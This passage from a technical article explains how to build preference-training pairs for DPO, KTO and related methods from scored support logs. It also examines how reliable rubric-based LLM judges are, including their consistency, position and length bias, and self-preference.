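Omitting this term would be harmless if $Z$ were about the same for every prompt. But $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over the reference model's answers, so it is large for prompts the model already answers well. The missing term is in effect the difference in difficulty between the two prompts.

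Ordinary pairs can't show how rewards compare across prompts, since they depend only on differences within a prompt. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves those differences unchanged, and *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that it doesn't change the best policy either.

### Easy questions beat hard ones

Suppose the judge scores replies out of 10. Replies to easy refund questions, about recent purchases, average 8. Replies to hard ones, about purchases more than 30 days old, average 5. A good reply to a hard question scores 7, and a routine reply to an easy one scores 8. If the team pairs these two replies by raw score, the good reply becomes the rejected answer.

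To see what this does to training, suppose that the reference model has three equally likely answers to each question, and treat the scores as rewards with $\beta=1$:

| | Hard question | Easy question |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the three answers | 3, 5, 7 | 7, 8, 9 |
| Average score | 5 | 8 |
| $\beta\log Z(x)$ | 6.04 | 8.31 |
| Answer in the pair | The one that scores 7 | The one that scores 8 |
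| Its probability under the reference model | 33% | 33% |
| Its probability under the best policy | 87% | 24% |

The best policy gives the good reply to the hard question far more often than the reference model does. It gives the routine reply to the easy question less often, because that question has a better answer. DPO would instead make the good reply less likely and the routine reply more likely.

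If the scores for each kind of question are normally distributed around their average with a standard deviation of 1, the easy question's answer wins 98% of the pairs that mix an easy question with a hard one. The label then mostly reflects which question was easier. Replies to easy questions also tend to grant refunds, while replies to hard ones tend to refuse them. Granted refunds would therefore mostly appear on the chosen side and refusals on the rejected side, and the policy would learn to favor granting refunds, which is the habit the team wants to remove.

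### Subtracting each prompt's average

One fix is to subtract the prompt's average score from each reply's score. The good reply then gets 7 − 5 = 2 and the routine one gets 8 − 8 = 0, so the label is correct. This also helps with the missing term, because subtracting $b(x)$ from every reward for a prompt lowers $\beta\log Z(x)$ by $b(x)$. The term would vanish if $b(x)$ equaled $\beta\log Z(x)$. The average only approximates that value, but in the example it reduces the term's size from about 2.3 to about 0.7.

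But the team needs several answers to a prompt to estimate its average score. With one logged answer, the average is that answer's own score, so every adjusted score is zero. Even four answers give only a rough estimate. If the scores for each prompt have a standard deviation of 1.6, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 1.1, which is large next to the adjusted gap of 2. A team with four answers to a prompt can also pair the best with the worst, so it doesn't need a second prompt.

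A version that takes less compute subtracts the average score for the prompt class, which the team can estimate from the log. This works to the extent that prompts within a class are equally hard. The class of late refunds, for example, might include both a plain request after 31 days and a harder dispute over when the parcel arrived. To check a class, the team can sample several answers to each of a few dozen of its prompts. If the average scores differ much more between prompts than sampling error would explain, the class is too broad.

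Another option is to build the adjustment into the question the judge answers. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024), annotators saw two instructions, each with its own response, and either decided which response better answered its own instruction or called the two equally good or bad. A judge could do the same, but it would have to estimate how good an answer to each request could be.

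### Reward models can learn across prompts

The objection to mixed pairs applies to DPO, but not to every method that learns from comparisons. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) found that comparisons between different prompts gave better reward models than comparisons within one prompt. They ran more than 12,000 experiments with six base models and two public datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness. To simulate human annotators, they used an existing reward model and added errors, more often when two answers were close in quality. They tested each new reward model by using it to pick the best of 500 answers to a prompt.

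The proposed explanation is that answers to different prompts usually differ more in quality, so annotators mislabel fewer pairs. In a worked example, annotators correctly label 67.5% of pairs made of two answers from the same model to the same prompt. If the variance in answer quality is ten times larger, they correctly label 84.3%. The experiments fit this explanation, since pairing across prompts helped most when the two answers to each prompt were the middle-ranked ones out of ten, and made little difference when they were the best and the worst.

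A separate reward model gives each prompt and answer an explicit score, so it can represent one prompt being easier than another. Its loss does not leave out a partition function. When the model later picks among answers to one prompt, any error that shifts all their scores equally cancels out. The experiment also assumed that the annotator's scores were comparable across prompts, which is doubtful if each request has its own rubric. A team with a rubric judge can already score answers, so it has less to gain from training a reward model.

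### Relative Preference Optimization

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Preference Optimization*, adapted DPO itself to mixed pairs. Their method, RPO, compares each chosen answer in a training batch with every rejected answer in it, and gives more weight to pairs with similar prompts. An embedding model first turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. For chosen answer $i$ and rejected answer $j$, with distance $d_{ij}$ between their prompts, the weight is

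$$\omega_{ij}=\frac{e^{-d_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{-d_{ik}/\tau}}.$$

The weights for each chosen answer add up to 1, and a lower temperature $\tau$ concentrates them on the closest prompts. RPO multiplies the DPO margin by $\omega_{ij}$, applies $-\log\sigma$ to the result and averages over all pairs in the batch.

Anyone implementing this from the printed formula could easily get it backwards, because Yin and colleagues write the distance as $\cos(\cdot,\cdot)$, which normally means cosine similarity. Their text calls it a distance, however, and their code computes 1 minus the similarity. *Diffusion-RPO* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on image generation, states this definition outright. For example, suppose $\tau=0.5$ and there are three rejected answers: one to the same prompt, one to a similar prompt at distance 0.2 and one to an unrelated prompt at distance 0.9. The correct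 weights are 0.54, 0.37 and 0.09. With similarity in place of distance, they would be 0.12, 0.17 and 0.71, so the answer to the unrelated prompt would get the most weight.

RPO doesn't estimate the missing difference in $\log Z$. Yin and colleagues argue that similar prompts should have similar values of $Z$, and that the weights suppress pairs with dissimilar prompts. They also list the assumption of a constant $Z$ among the method's limitations. The assumption is risky for a support log, because two requests can have almost the same wording but differ greatly in difficulty. "Can I return these after 28 days?" and "Can I return these after 40 days?" would have nearly the same embedding, but only the second is likely to lead the assistant to invent an exception.

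The results are now mainly of historical interest, since the base models date from 2023. Yin and colleagues trained on public datasets of dialogues and forum-post summaries. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers with the ones that people had preferred in the original data. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won:

| Method | Dialogue, LLaMA2-7B | Dialogue, LLaMA2-13B | Dialogue, Mistral-7B | Summaries, Mistral-7B |
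|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.67 | 63.28 | 72.26 | 48.83 |
| KTO | 67.78 | 71.48 | 61.13 | 39.45 |
| RPO, pairs split up and shuffled | 61.33 | 70.31 | 75.00 | 50.39 |
| RPO, pairs kept together | 68.75 | 72.66 | 78.52 | 50.00 |

Each figure comes from 256 comparisons and has a standard error of about 3 points, so many of the differences could be due to chance. The similarity weights do seem to matter. When every pair in a batch counted equally, the Mistral result for dialogue fell to 68.36, below DPO's.

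The row with shuffled pairs looks closest to a production log, and RPO beat DPO in three of its four columns. But the labels came from people who had compared two answers to the same prompt, so a chosen answer was good for its prompt, however hard the prompt was. Scores from a log don't account for prompt difficulty unless the team adjusts them first.

### KTO: learning from single answers

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, set out the method that needs only a good-or-bad label for each answer. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. In DPO, the rejected answer plays the part of that reference point. KTO uses a number $z_0$ that all the examples in a small batch share:

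$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(\rho-z_0)\big)\big] & \text{for a good answer}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-\rho)\big)\big] & \text{for a bad answer}\end{cases}\qquad \rho=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

In principle, $z_0$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. KTO estimates it with little compute by matching each prompt in the batch with another prompt's answer, averaging the log-ratios of these mismatched examples and replacing a negative average with zero. If the policy makes good answers more likely only by making all sorts of text more likely, $z_0$ rises too and the loss doesn't improve.

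The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ correct for an imbalance between good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making the total weight of the good examples between 1 and 1.5 times that of the bad ones. With $\lambda_D=1$, a log with 9,500 good answers and 500 bad ones would need $\lambda_U$ between about 13 and 19. They suggest a higher $\lambda_U$ when avoiding bad answers is the priority, as with invented refunds.

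On UltraFeedback, KTO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics problems from 39.0 to 53.5, while DPO raised it only to 40.0. On tests of general knowledge and coding, the differences were less than a point. With only one answer kept for each prompt, KTO still reached 50.0 in mathematics. In another experiment, it beat DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples. They didn't test the opposite imbalance, with few bad examples, which is more usual in production logs.

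These labels also came from comparisons within a prompt, even in the runs that kept only one answer. A team that labels logged answers with a score threshold loses that comparison. With a cut-off of 7.5, the routine reply to the easy question would count as good and the good reply to the hard one as bad. Prompt difficulty then confounds KTO's labels, as it does mixed pairs. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) adds that KTO assumes the same partition function for every prompt in a batch.

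Basing the label on a criterion that means the same for every prompt is safer. For example, an answer that promises something the refund policy doesn't allow is bad whether the question was easy or hard. Hard questions will still supply most of the bad examples, so the team should check that it also has good answers to hard questions. Otherwise the model may learn to avoid whatever is typical of replies to late refund requests, including refusals.

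DPO gives the most gradient weight to examples that the policy gets badly wrong, whereas KTO's weight shrinks as $\beta(\rho-z_0)$ moves far from zero in either direction. At −4, a good example gets about 7% of the weight it would get at zero. This limits the damage from wrong labels, but it can also keep the policy from learning correct examples that are difficult. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore expect DPO to do better when the pairs are consistent and have few errors, and KTO when the labels are noisy or there are no pairs.

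*Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* instead proposes learning the missing quantity, the scaled log of the partition function, which in the table above is 6.04 for the hard question and 8.31 for the easy one. Its method, direct reward optimization, takes one scored answer per prompt and trains a second function, $V(x)$, alongside the policy to estimate this quantity. The method keeps the numerical score and accounts for the prompt's difficulty, but it needs a good estimate of $V(x)$. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) describes a method for the same kind of data that does not use $V(x)$.

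### Adding a few real pairs to a large log

A team may have a few hundred pairs that staff have labelled and many thousands of single answers. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, combine the two:

1. The policy trains on the labelled pairs. Its reward for an answer is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, times a constant.
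2. The method estimates how these rewards are distributed among the chosen answers and among the rejected ones, and finds the threshold that would misclassify the fewest.
3. It marks each single answer above the threshold as good and each one below it as bad.
4. Training relies on the pairs at first and gradually gives more weight to the single answers. The method keeps updating the threshold as the policy changes.

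Trained on 611 pairs and about 20,800 single answers, Mistral-7B had a length-adjusted win rate of 26.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests how well models follow instructions. The best of six other methods reached 18.2% with the same pairs and 19.1% with ten times as many. With Llama-3-8B, the method had no advantage at 611 pairs (14.8% against 14.9%) but had one at 6,113 (20.7% against 16.7%).

The single answers came from UltraChat, a dataset that developers use as example answers, so most were probably worth imitating. A log contains real failures, and an answer's average log-probability is a poor way to find them. The invented exception is fluent and may well be what the model tends to write. The threshold is also the same for all prompts, so answers to unusual requests are more likely to be labelled bad because they are less predictable. A team with a rubric judge can score the whole log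 directly and has little need for the method. It makes more sense where only staff can judge the answers and their time is scarce.

### When to sample again for the same prompt

For most failed traces, running the logged prompt again is better than pairing answers to different prompts. Each extra answer takes one call to the model and one to the judge. Both answers then have the same difficulty, refund policy and order record, and the DPO formula holds without further assumptions. If every sample invents an exception, a corrected answer can be used as the chosen one.

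If the team can't replay a trace but the log still contains the model's input, the team can use it as a single KTO example, labeled by whether the answer broke the refund policy. If the policy or the order date is missing from the log, the judge can't check whether the answer was right, and the team should leave the trace out.

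## How are rubric scores produced, and how far can they be trusted?

All the ways of building pairs described so far depend on the judge's scores. How far a team can trust those scores depends on whether the judge would give the same score again, whether people would agree with it, and whether the rubric measures something the business or its customers care about. A judge can give the same score every time and still be wrong, so each of these needs its own evidence.

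### From criteria to a score

Yu and colleagues, who built preference pairs for questions about images, describe their scoring in enough detail to copy. Several models each draft a rubric for a question, and another model call merges the drafts, keeping the criteria that appear in most of them. Each criterion should cover a single point that the judge can check against facts. It has a reference stating what a correct answer would contain, and a weight of 3 if a mistake makes the answer wrong, 2 if it noticeably affects the user, or 1 if the point is only helpful. Essential criteria are those that any sound answer must meet, and the rest are additional.

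If a trustworthy answer to the question already exists, the drafting model checks it against every essential criterion and treats any criterion the answer fails as a mistake in the rubric. This check is worthwhile, since *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) found that the expert-written example answers in HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, did not score highly on the benchmark's expert-written rubrics.

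The judge explains each mark in a sentence or two. With three marks for each criterion and the median counting, the two replies to the headphones customer might score as follows:

| Criterion (and reference) | Type and weight | Logged answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises only what the refund policy allows (refunds within 30 days, store credit within 60, no exceptions) | Essential, 3 | 0, 0, 0.5 → 0 | 1, 1, 1 → 1 |
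| Compares the purchase date with the limit (40 days, so 10 days late) | Additional, 2 | 1, 1, 1 → 1 | 0.5, 1, 0.5 → 0.5 |
| Names a remedy that is open to the customer (store credit, for another 20 days) | Additional, 2 | 0, 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1, 1 → 1 |
| Acknowledges the customer's disappointment | Additional, 1 | 1, 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0, 0.5 → 0 |
| Weighted sum, out of 8 | | 3 | 6 |

The last criterion replaces "keeps a friendly tone" in the earlier rubric, because a judge can check an acknowledgement more easily than a tone. Taking the median removes the stray half mark for the invented exception. Unlike the earlier formula, this one doesn't divide by the total weight, so the scale depends on the rubric, and a score of 6 that is good out of 8 would be poor out of 20.

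Yu and colleagues tested whether rubrics make a judge more accurate, using five sets of paired answers to image questions and counting how often the judge picked the better answer. With a rubric, a 30-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy rose from 71.73% to 74.83%, about the same as GPT-5.4 without one (74.91%). Its accuracy rose by 6 and 8 points on two benchmarks for reward models, but by only 1.4 points on each of two collections of users' votes, and it fell by 1.6 points on the fifth set. A 32-billion-parameter judge improved from 73.90% to 75.05% with a rubric. Telling the judges to reason step by step without a rubric made the 30-billion-parameter judge less accurate and the 32-billion-parameter judge only slightly more accurate.

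Even with a rubric, scores can be inconsistent. In one worked example, the user asks whether a door is open, and an additional criterion concerns a door on the left of the picture. Neither answer mentions that door, yet the judge gave 0 to one and 0.5 to the other, which was better in other respects.

### Would the judge give the same score again?

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested this with 29 tasks in ten categories, such as writing, coding and general knowledge. Each task had one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o, both of high quality. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared the answers 50 times, in random order, and also scored each answer on its own 50 times, from 1 to 10. The flip rate is the share of comparisons that differed from the most common verdict:

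$$\text{FR}=1-\frac{\max(n_A,n_B,n_{\text{tie}})}{N}.$$

Here $n_A$, $n_B$ and $n_{\text{tie}}$ count the verdicts for each answer and for a tie, and $N$ is the number of runs. The average flip rate was 13.6%, but it varied widely between questions. Each judge was completely consistent on about a third of them and had a flip rate above 20% on 8 of the 29 questions. The highest rate was 56%, which is possible only because the judge could also declare a tie.

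The scores and the direct comparisons often didn't match. On average, the answers' mean scores differed by only 0.19 points with one judge and 0.36 with the other, and neither judge scored one model's answers significantly higher overall. Yet in direct comparisons, the judges often picked the same winner repeatedly. Judges can therefore pick a winner consistently even when the difference in quality is very small. The scale may also have hidden some real differences, since both answers averaged more than 9 out of 10. This gives teams that build preference pairs a reason to keep the scores as well as the verdict.

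The scores were noisy too. When a judge scored the same answer repeatedly, the standard deviation was about 0.6 points, so a single 8 and a single 9 could easily belong to equally good answers. Averaging three runs would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.35. Noise made up 45% of the variance in scores, though that share would probably be smaller in a log with obvious failures, because the real differences in quality would be larger.

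Repeating a comparison helps less than one might expect. If every verdict had a 13.6% chance of being a flip, the majority of three runs would be wrong about 5% of the time. Yagubyan measured about 10%, taking the majority of all 50 runs as correct. Most of the flips come from close questions, where three runs are too few to give a reliable verdict. Across all questions, 11 runs were needed to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. For the less stable half of the questions, 15 runs were needed to match it 90% of the time.

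Setting a judge's temperature to 0 removes most of the randomness from its choice of words. This cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. But a judge that gives the same verdict every time may be repeating a mistake. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. The two judges also disagreed on 7 of the 29 questions.

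These figures come from closely matched answers and two small, fairly old judges, so they are probably worse than a team would see with a current judge and a more varied log. Yes-or-no marks on single criteria look much steadier. In Tkachenko and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 mini gave the same mark on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs. GPT-5 mini is newer than the other two judges, so the simpler task may explain only part of the difference.

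### Do the scores agree with people's judgments?

Rubricon is a method for having a language model write rubrics. To find out how closely its rubrics match those of experts, Tkachenko and colleagues collected answers to each task from eight models. GPT-5 mini scored all eight against the generated rubric and again against an expert-written one. The researchers then compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which, if there are no ties, is

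$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of answers and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of answer $i$. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. The average over four benchmarks was 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the best alternative method. This number shows how much the ranking depends on who wrote the rubric. It doesn't compare the judge with human graders, because the same judge applied both rubrics.

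A correlation of 0.43 allows a lot of disagreement. With eight answers, the correlation would be this high even if the experts' top five came out in reverse order, and so did their bottom three. The experts' favourite would then be fifth under the other rubric. Most of the eight models were strong, however, and the replies in a log that mixes honest ones with invented exceptions should be easier to rank.

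Agreement with people's preferences was also modest. Tkachenko and colleagues used 1,147 pairs of answers from a deliberately hard benchmark. In about half of the comparisons, the two scores differed by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. In those, people preferred the higher-scoring answer 59.8% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

The judge can also misapply a good rubric. On more than 3,400 marks for professional tasks, GPT-5 mini's agreement with experts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.581, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means complete agreement. On a sample of 367 criteria, the judge gave the same mark as the experts 72.5% of the time, compared with 64.0% for people without the relevant expertise. Checking a promise against a 30-day limit is easier than most of these tasks if the judge can see the policy.

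Tkachenko and colleagues gave their judge only the answer and one criterion, without the user's request. A criterion such as "promises only what the refund policy allows" would be useless to that judge. It would have to say "does not promise a cash refund for this 40-day-old purchase" instead.

Agreement also varies between criteria. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, compared twelve judges with human preferences on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. People had chosen the better answer, or declared a tie, separately for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The measure was macro-F1, which gives each of the three possible verdicts equal weight. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.1 out of 100 on overall quality, close to the best judge's 51.0. On truthfulness it scored 28.8, slightly below the 29.4 that a judge would get by always giving the most common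 verdict. A shop that had checked only its judge's overall verdicts could miss that the judge was no use for catching invented exceptions. (Only one person labelled each pair, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be human ones.)

Judging each of the five criteria in a separate call, rather than all of them in one call, made almost no difference to the average. But when the judges also had to explain their verdicts, separate calls lowered macro-F1 by 3 points.

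### How to improve a rubric

Rubricon starts with five drafts and tests every criterion on sample answers from a strong model and a weak one. The difference in pass rates shows whether a criterion is useful:

$$e(c)=\text{pass rate of the strong model}-\text{pass rate of the weak model}.$$

A criterion that both models always meet doesn't separate good answers from bad ones. If the weak model meets a criterion more often than the strong one, that criterion may reward the wrong thing, and the method drops it when $e(c)$ is below −0.10. For the shop, "gives the customer what they asked for" might fail this test, since the assistant that invents exceptions would meet it more often than the honest one.

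Rubricon also looks for missing criteria. One model writes a poor answer whose flaws the rubric might overlook, another lists the flaws, and those that the rubric doesn't cover become new criteria. This step produced the largest gain in the first round, raising the correlation with expert rubrics from 0.362 to 0.388. A production log already contains suitable answers, which are the bad replies that received high scores because of a gap in the rubric or a mistake by the judge.

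The correlation rose from 0.359 for an average draft to 0.428 after two rounds. Simply pooling all five drafts gave a correlation of 0.402 and rubrics with an average of 103 criteria, compared with about 32 in Rubricon's final rubrics.

Imperfect rubrics can still be useful for training. On HealthBench, the correlation between Rubricon's rubrics and the doctors' was only 0.388. When Tkachenko and colleagues used the generated rubrics as rewards in reinforcement learning, the trained model scored 20.5% higher than the original on held-out prompts, under the doctors' rubrics. They didn't test preference pairs.

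### Do higher scores mean better results?

Even a rubric that experts like may measure the wrong things. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, compared rubric scores with actual sales at a Chinese matchmaking service, where parents pay for help in finding a partner for their adult child. They took 60 conversations between parents and human sales agents, 25 of which had led to a payment. Claude Opus 4.6 scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. The table shows how strongly each criterion correlated with a sale, along with its weight in the original rubric and in a revised one:

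| Criterion | Correlation with a sale | Original weight | Revised weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out what the customer needs | 0.368 | 20% | 10% |
| Pacing (knowing when to press on and when to wait) | 0.354 | 20% | 40% |
| Empathy | 0.178 | 20% | 10% |
| Accuracy about products and prices | 0.156 | 10% | 15% |
| Handling objections | 0.143 | 15% | 15% |
| Consistency with the brand | 0.138 | 5% | 10% |
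| Memory of the conversation | 0.018 | 10% | 0% |

Only the first two correlations were statistically significant after a correction for testing seven criteria. The original weighted total had a correlation of 0.272, lower than either of them, because the other criteria diluted it. The revised weights raised it to 0.351. (Part of that increase comes from a different treatment of missing scores, which by itself put the original weights at 0.291.)

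All these figures are uncertain because they come from only 60 conversations, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the best criteria really correlate with sales more strongly than the total score does. They had chosen the revised weights after a pilot with 14 conversations, which may explain why they halved the weight of the criterion with the highest correlation. The correlations also don't show that better pacing causes sales. A parent who already wants to buy raises few objections, which makes the agent's pacing look good.

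The pilot mixed human agents with an AI agent, which made its average scores misleading. Conversations without a sale averaged 2.70, against 2.48 for those with one, which suggested that the rubric rewarded the wrong behaviour. But the AI scored well on memory, and all three sales came from human agents. In the larger sample, which contained only human agents, conversations that led to a sale scored higher. A shop that pools logs from several versions of its assistant could be misled in the same way.

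The shop also needs to choose carefully which outcome it checks its scores against. If it set its weights by thumbs-up ratings, it might reduce the weight of honesty, because the invented refund earned a thumbs-up. Sales can also be misleading. In half of the successful conversations that Chen and colleagues examined, trust broke down after the purchase, and 43% mentioned a refund. The shop would do better to use later outcomes, such as whether the customer complains or staff have to withdraw a promise.

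### Length, position and self-preference

Averaging several runs reduces random judge error but not systematic error, such as the common preference for long answers. In Mikhailov and colleagues' data, judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time and people 60.2%. On overall quality, judges and people showed no real difference when the two answers had similar lengths. When one answer was at least twice as long, judges chose the longer one 9.1 percentage points more often than people did. Longer answers may also differ in content, so length may not be the only cause.

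When a judge compares two answers directly, their order affects the verdict. On average, the judges kept their verdict in only 64.8% of cases after the answers were swapped, from 31% for Qwen2.5-7B to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4. Judges that chose the same position both times usually chose the first.

Scoring one answer at a time avoids this problem, but Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found a related one. They gave judges a list of five score descriptions and rotated it so that each score appeared equally often in each place. An unbiased judge would choose each place 20% of the time. When rating news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B was biased toward the first place, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no bias. Reordering the score descriptions changed the top-ranked answer for 15%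 to 41% of prompts. The order of the criteria also affected the scores.

Yu and colleagues ran the same prompt three times and took the median, but this can't correct the problem because the order is the same each time. Shuffling the order for each run requires no extra runs. For the judges that benefited, three random orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten gave.

Judges are also too lenient when scoring their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured how often judges passed answers on criteria they had definitely failed. Even on criteria simple enough for a program to check, such as "no commas", eleven of the twelve judges passed their own failures more often than those of unrelated models, although for most of them the difference could have been due to chance. On tests of computer code,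 GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures. Part of the reason is that a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot, but among answers of similar difficulty the ratio was still between 7 and 15.

On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave its own answers between 4 and 5 extra points out of 100, relative to how it scored other models' answers, and Gemma-3-4B gave its own almost 11. The two Llama models showed no clear self-preference. The bias was stronger for criteria about communication and for negative criteria, which take points away from an answer that meets them. The stronger bias on negative criteria is a reason to write "promises only what the refund policy allows" instead of subtracting points for an invented exception. Self-preference was weaker with rubrics than in direct comparisons.

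If both answers in a pair come from the same model, any bonus the judge gives that model applies to both and mostly cancels out. It doesn't cancel if the logged answer comes from another company's model and the new one comes from the judge's own model family.

In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference without removing it. But judges also share many of their mistakes. Mikhailov and colleagues found that the five best judges agreed with one another more than with people (kappa of 0.46 versus 0.28). In 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human annotator disagreed, most often because the judges picked a winner where the person saw a tie. A vote among the five did slightly worse than the best judge alone.

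Reading the judge's explanations won't expose these mistakes either. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people the explanations without the answers. In 87% of the cases where the judge was wrong, readers could tell which verdict it had given, and the explanation pointed to the correct verdict in only 2%. To find these mistakes, a reviewer has to read the trace itself.

### What a total score hides

Suppose two more replies to the headphones customer each score 5 out of 8 on the rubric above. One is warm, gives the dates and mentions store credit, but also promises a refund under an invented exception. It fails only the first criterion and loses 3 points. The other offers store credit and promises nothing the policy forbids, but it is curt and doesn't mention the purchase date. It loses 2 points for the date and 1 for the missing acknowledgement. The shop could send the second reply but not the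 first, even though their scores are equal.

Raising the weight of the first criterion would separate these two replies, but a long enough list of minor criteria could still outweigh it. Yu and colleagues therefore check the essential criteria separately from the total when they choose pairs. Their trained model averaged 61.01 on a broad set of image questions with this check and 58.36 without it. The matchmaking service did something similar when it tested two new versions of its AI agent. It approved the one with the lower quality score, 2.91 against 2.99, because the other had failed a safety test about recognising when a customer says no.

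Conflicts between criteria are fairly common. In 10.2% of Mikhailov and colleagues' comparisons, people preferred one answer on one criterion and the other answer on another. Adding the weighted marks into a total resolves these conflicts but leaves no record of them. If the team also stores each mark, it can later find every reply that failed the criterion on promises, whatever its total.

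## How far apart should the chosen and rejected scores be?

A team that has several scored answers to one prompt must decide which to pair. Six answers allow 15 pairs, and 200 allow 19,900. The usual rule takes the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. This gives the widest score gap, so random judge error is less likely to have reversed the label. However, the DPO loss doesn't contain the scores, so the gap can affect training only through the two answers the team picks.

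### When more samples make the model worse

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested the rule with up to 400 samples per prompt. They used DPO to train two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B: one they had first trained on example answers, and the developers' own instruction-following version. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, and the reward model ArmoRM scored the answers. The main measure was the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, or how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a fixed GPT-4 model's, corrected for length.

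Llama-3-8B-Instruct started at 23.75. Pairing the highest-scored response with the lowest-scored one raised this to 31.86 with two samples per prompt, 45.23 with five and 46.88 with twenty. It then fell to 42.98 with 60 samples and 42.01 with 400. Training loss was lower with more samples, so the decline could not be detected from it.

To find a better rule, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each prompt and computed the mean and standard deviation (sd) of their scores. They then picked out seven answers: the lowest, the highest, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. Seven answers allow 21 pairings. The researchers built a dataset for each pairing and trained all four models on each dataset, which made 84 trained models. The table gives the win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the chosen answer across the top:

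| Rejected answer | Mean − 2 sd | Mean − 1 sd | Mean | Mean + 1 sd | Mean + 2 sd | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25.42 | 32.22 | 37.72 | 39.20 | 42.63 | 43.11 |
| Mean − 2 sd | | 29.58 | 38.79 | 44.94 | 48.18 | 48.12 |
| Mean − 1 sd | | | 31.34 | 43.71 | 47.73 | 47.79 |
| Mean | | | | 36.00 | 47.81 | 47.69 |
| Mean + 1 sd | | | | | 34.63 | 38.14 |
| Mean + 2 sd | | | | | | 25.94 |

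The best win rate, 48.18, came from pairing a chosen answer two standard deviations above the mean score with a rejected answer two below it. That is 5 points better than pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring of the same 200 answers (43.11), and 3 points better than pairing the highest and lowest of five. Pairs of two good answers helped much less. When the chosen answer was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected one was one above, the win rate was only 34.63.

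In this table, the win rate varies with the quality of the chosen answer as well as the width of the gap. Three pairings have a gap of two standard deviations, and their win rates rise from 38.79 to 43.71 to 47.81 as the chosen answer improves. The order was the same for the two models that Xiao and colleagues had trained on example answers themselves, though not for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Once the chosen answer was good enough, moving the rejected one anywhere between the mean and two standard deviations below it changed the win rate by less than half a point. Only the very lowest rejected answers reduced the win rate noticeably, probably because an extreme score so often belongs to an outlier. When the researchers added points further out, the win rate with the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one fell from 48.12 to 44.10 as the rejected answer moved from two to three standard deviations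 below the mean.

The results for all four models were:

| Model | Before DPO | Highest against lowest of 5 | Highest against lowest of 200 | +2 sd against −2 sd | Highest against −2 sd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7.50 | 16.58 | 16.82 | 19.45 | 19.07 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.75 | 45.23 | 43.11 | 48.18 | 48.12 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.90 | 16.03 | 15.86 | 18.09 | 19.59 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.63 | 30.96 | 33.49 | 32.62 | 34.23 |

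Mistral-7B-Instruct was the exception, as pairing the highest- and lowest-scored of 200 answers worked slightly better on it than the pairing that was best for Llama. When Xiao and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 samples, the answers at two standard deviations beat the extremes by more than before, 50.71 to 42.01.

### The lowest of five random samples

Estimating standard deviations takes many samples, so Xiao and colleagues propose a rule that doesn't need them. The rejected answer is the lowest-scoring of five random samples, and the chosen answer is the highest-scoring of all the samples. With this rule, win rates generally rose as the number of samples grew from 5 to 200, apart from a slight dip for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. With a different reward model, Skywork, win rates rose and then levelled off. Scores on standard tests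 of knowledge and school mathematics did not fall.

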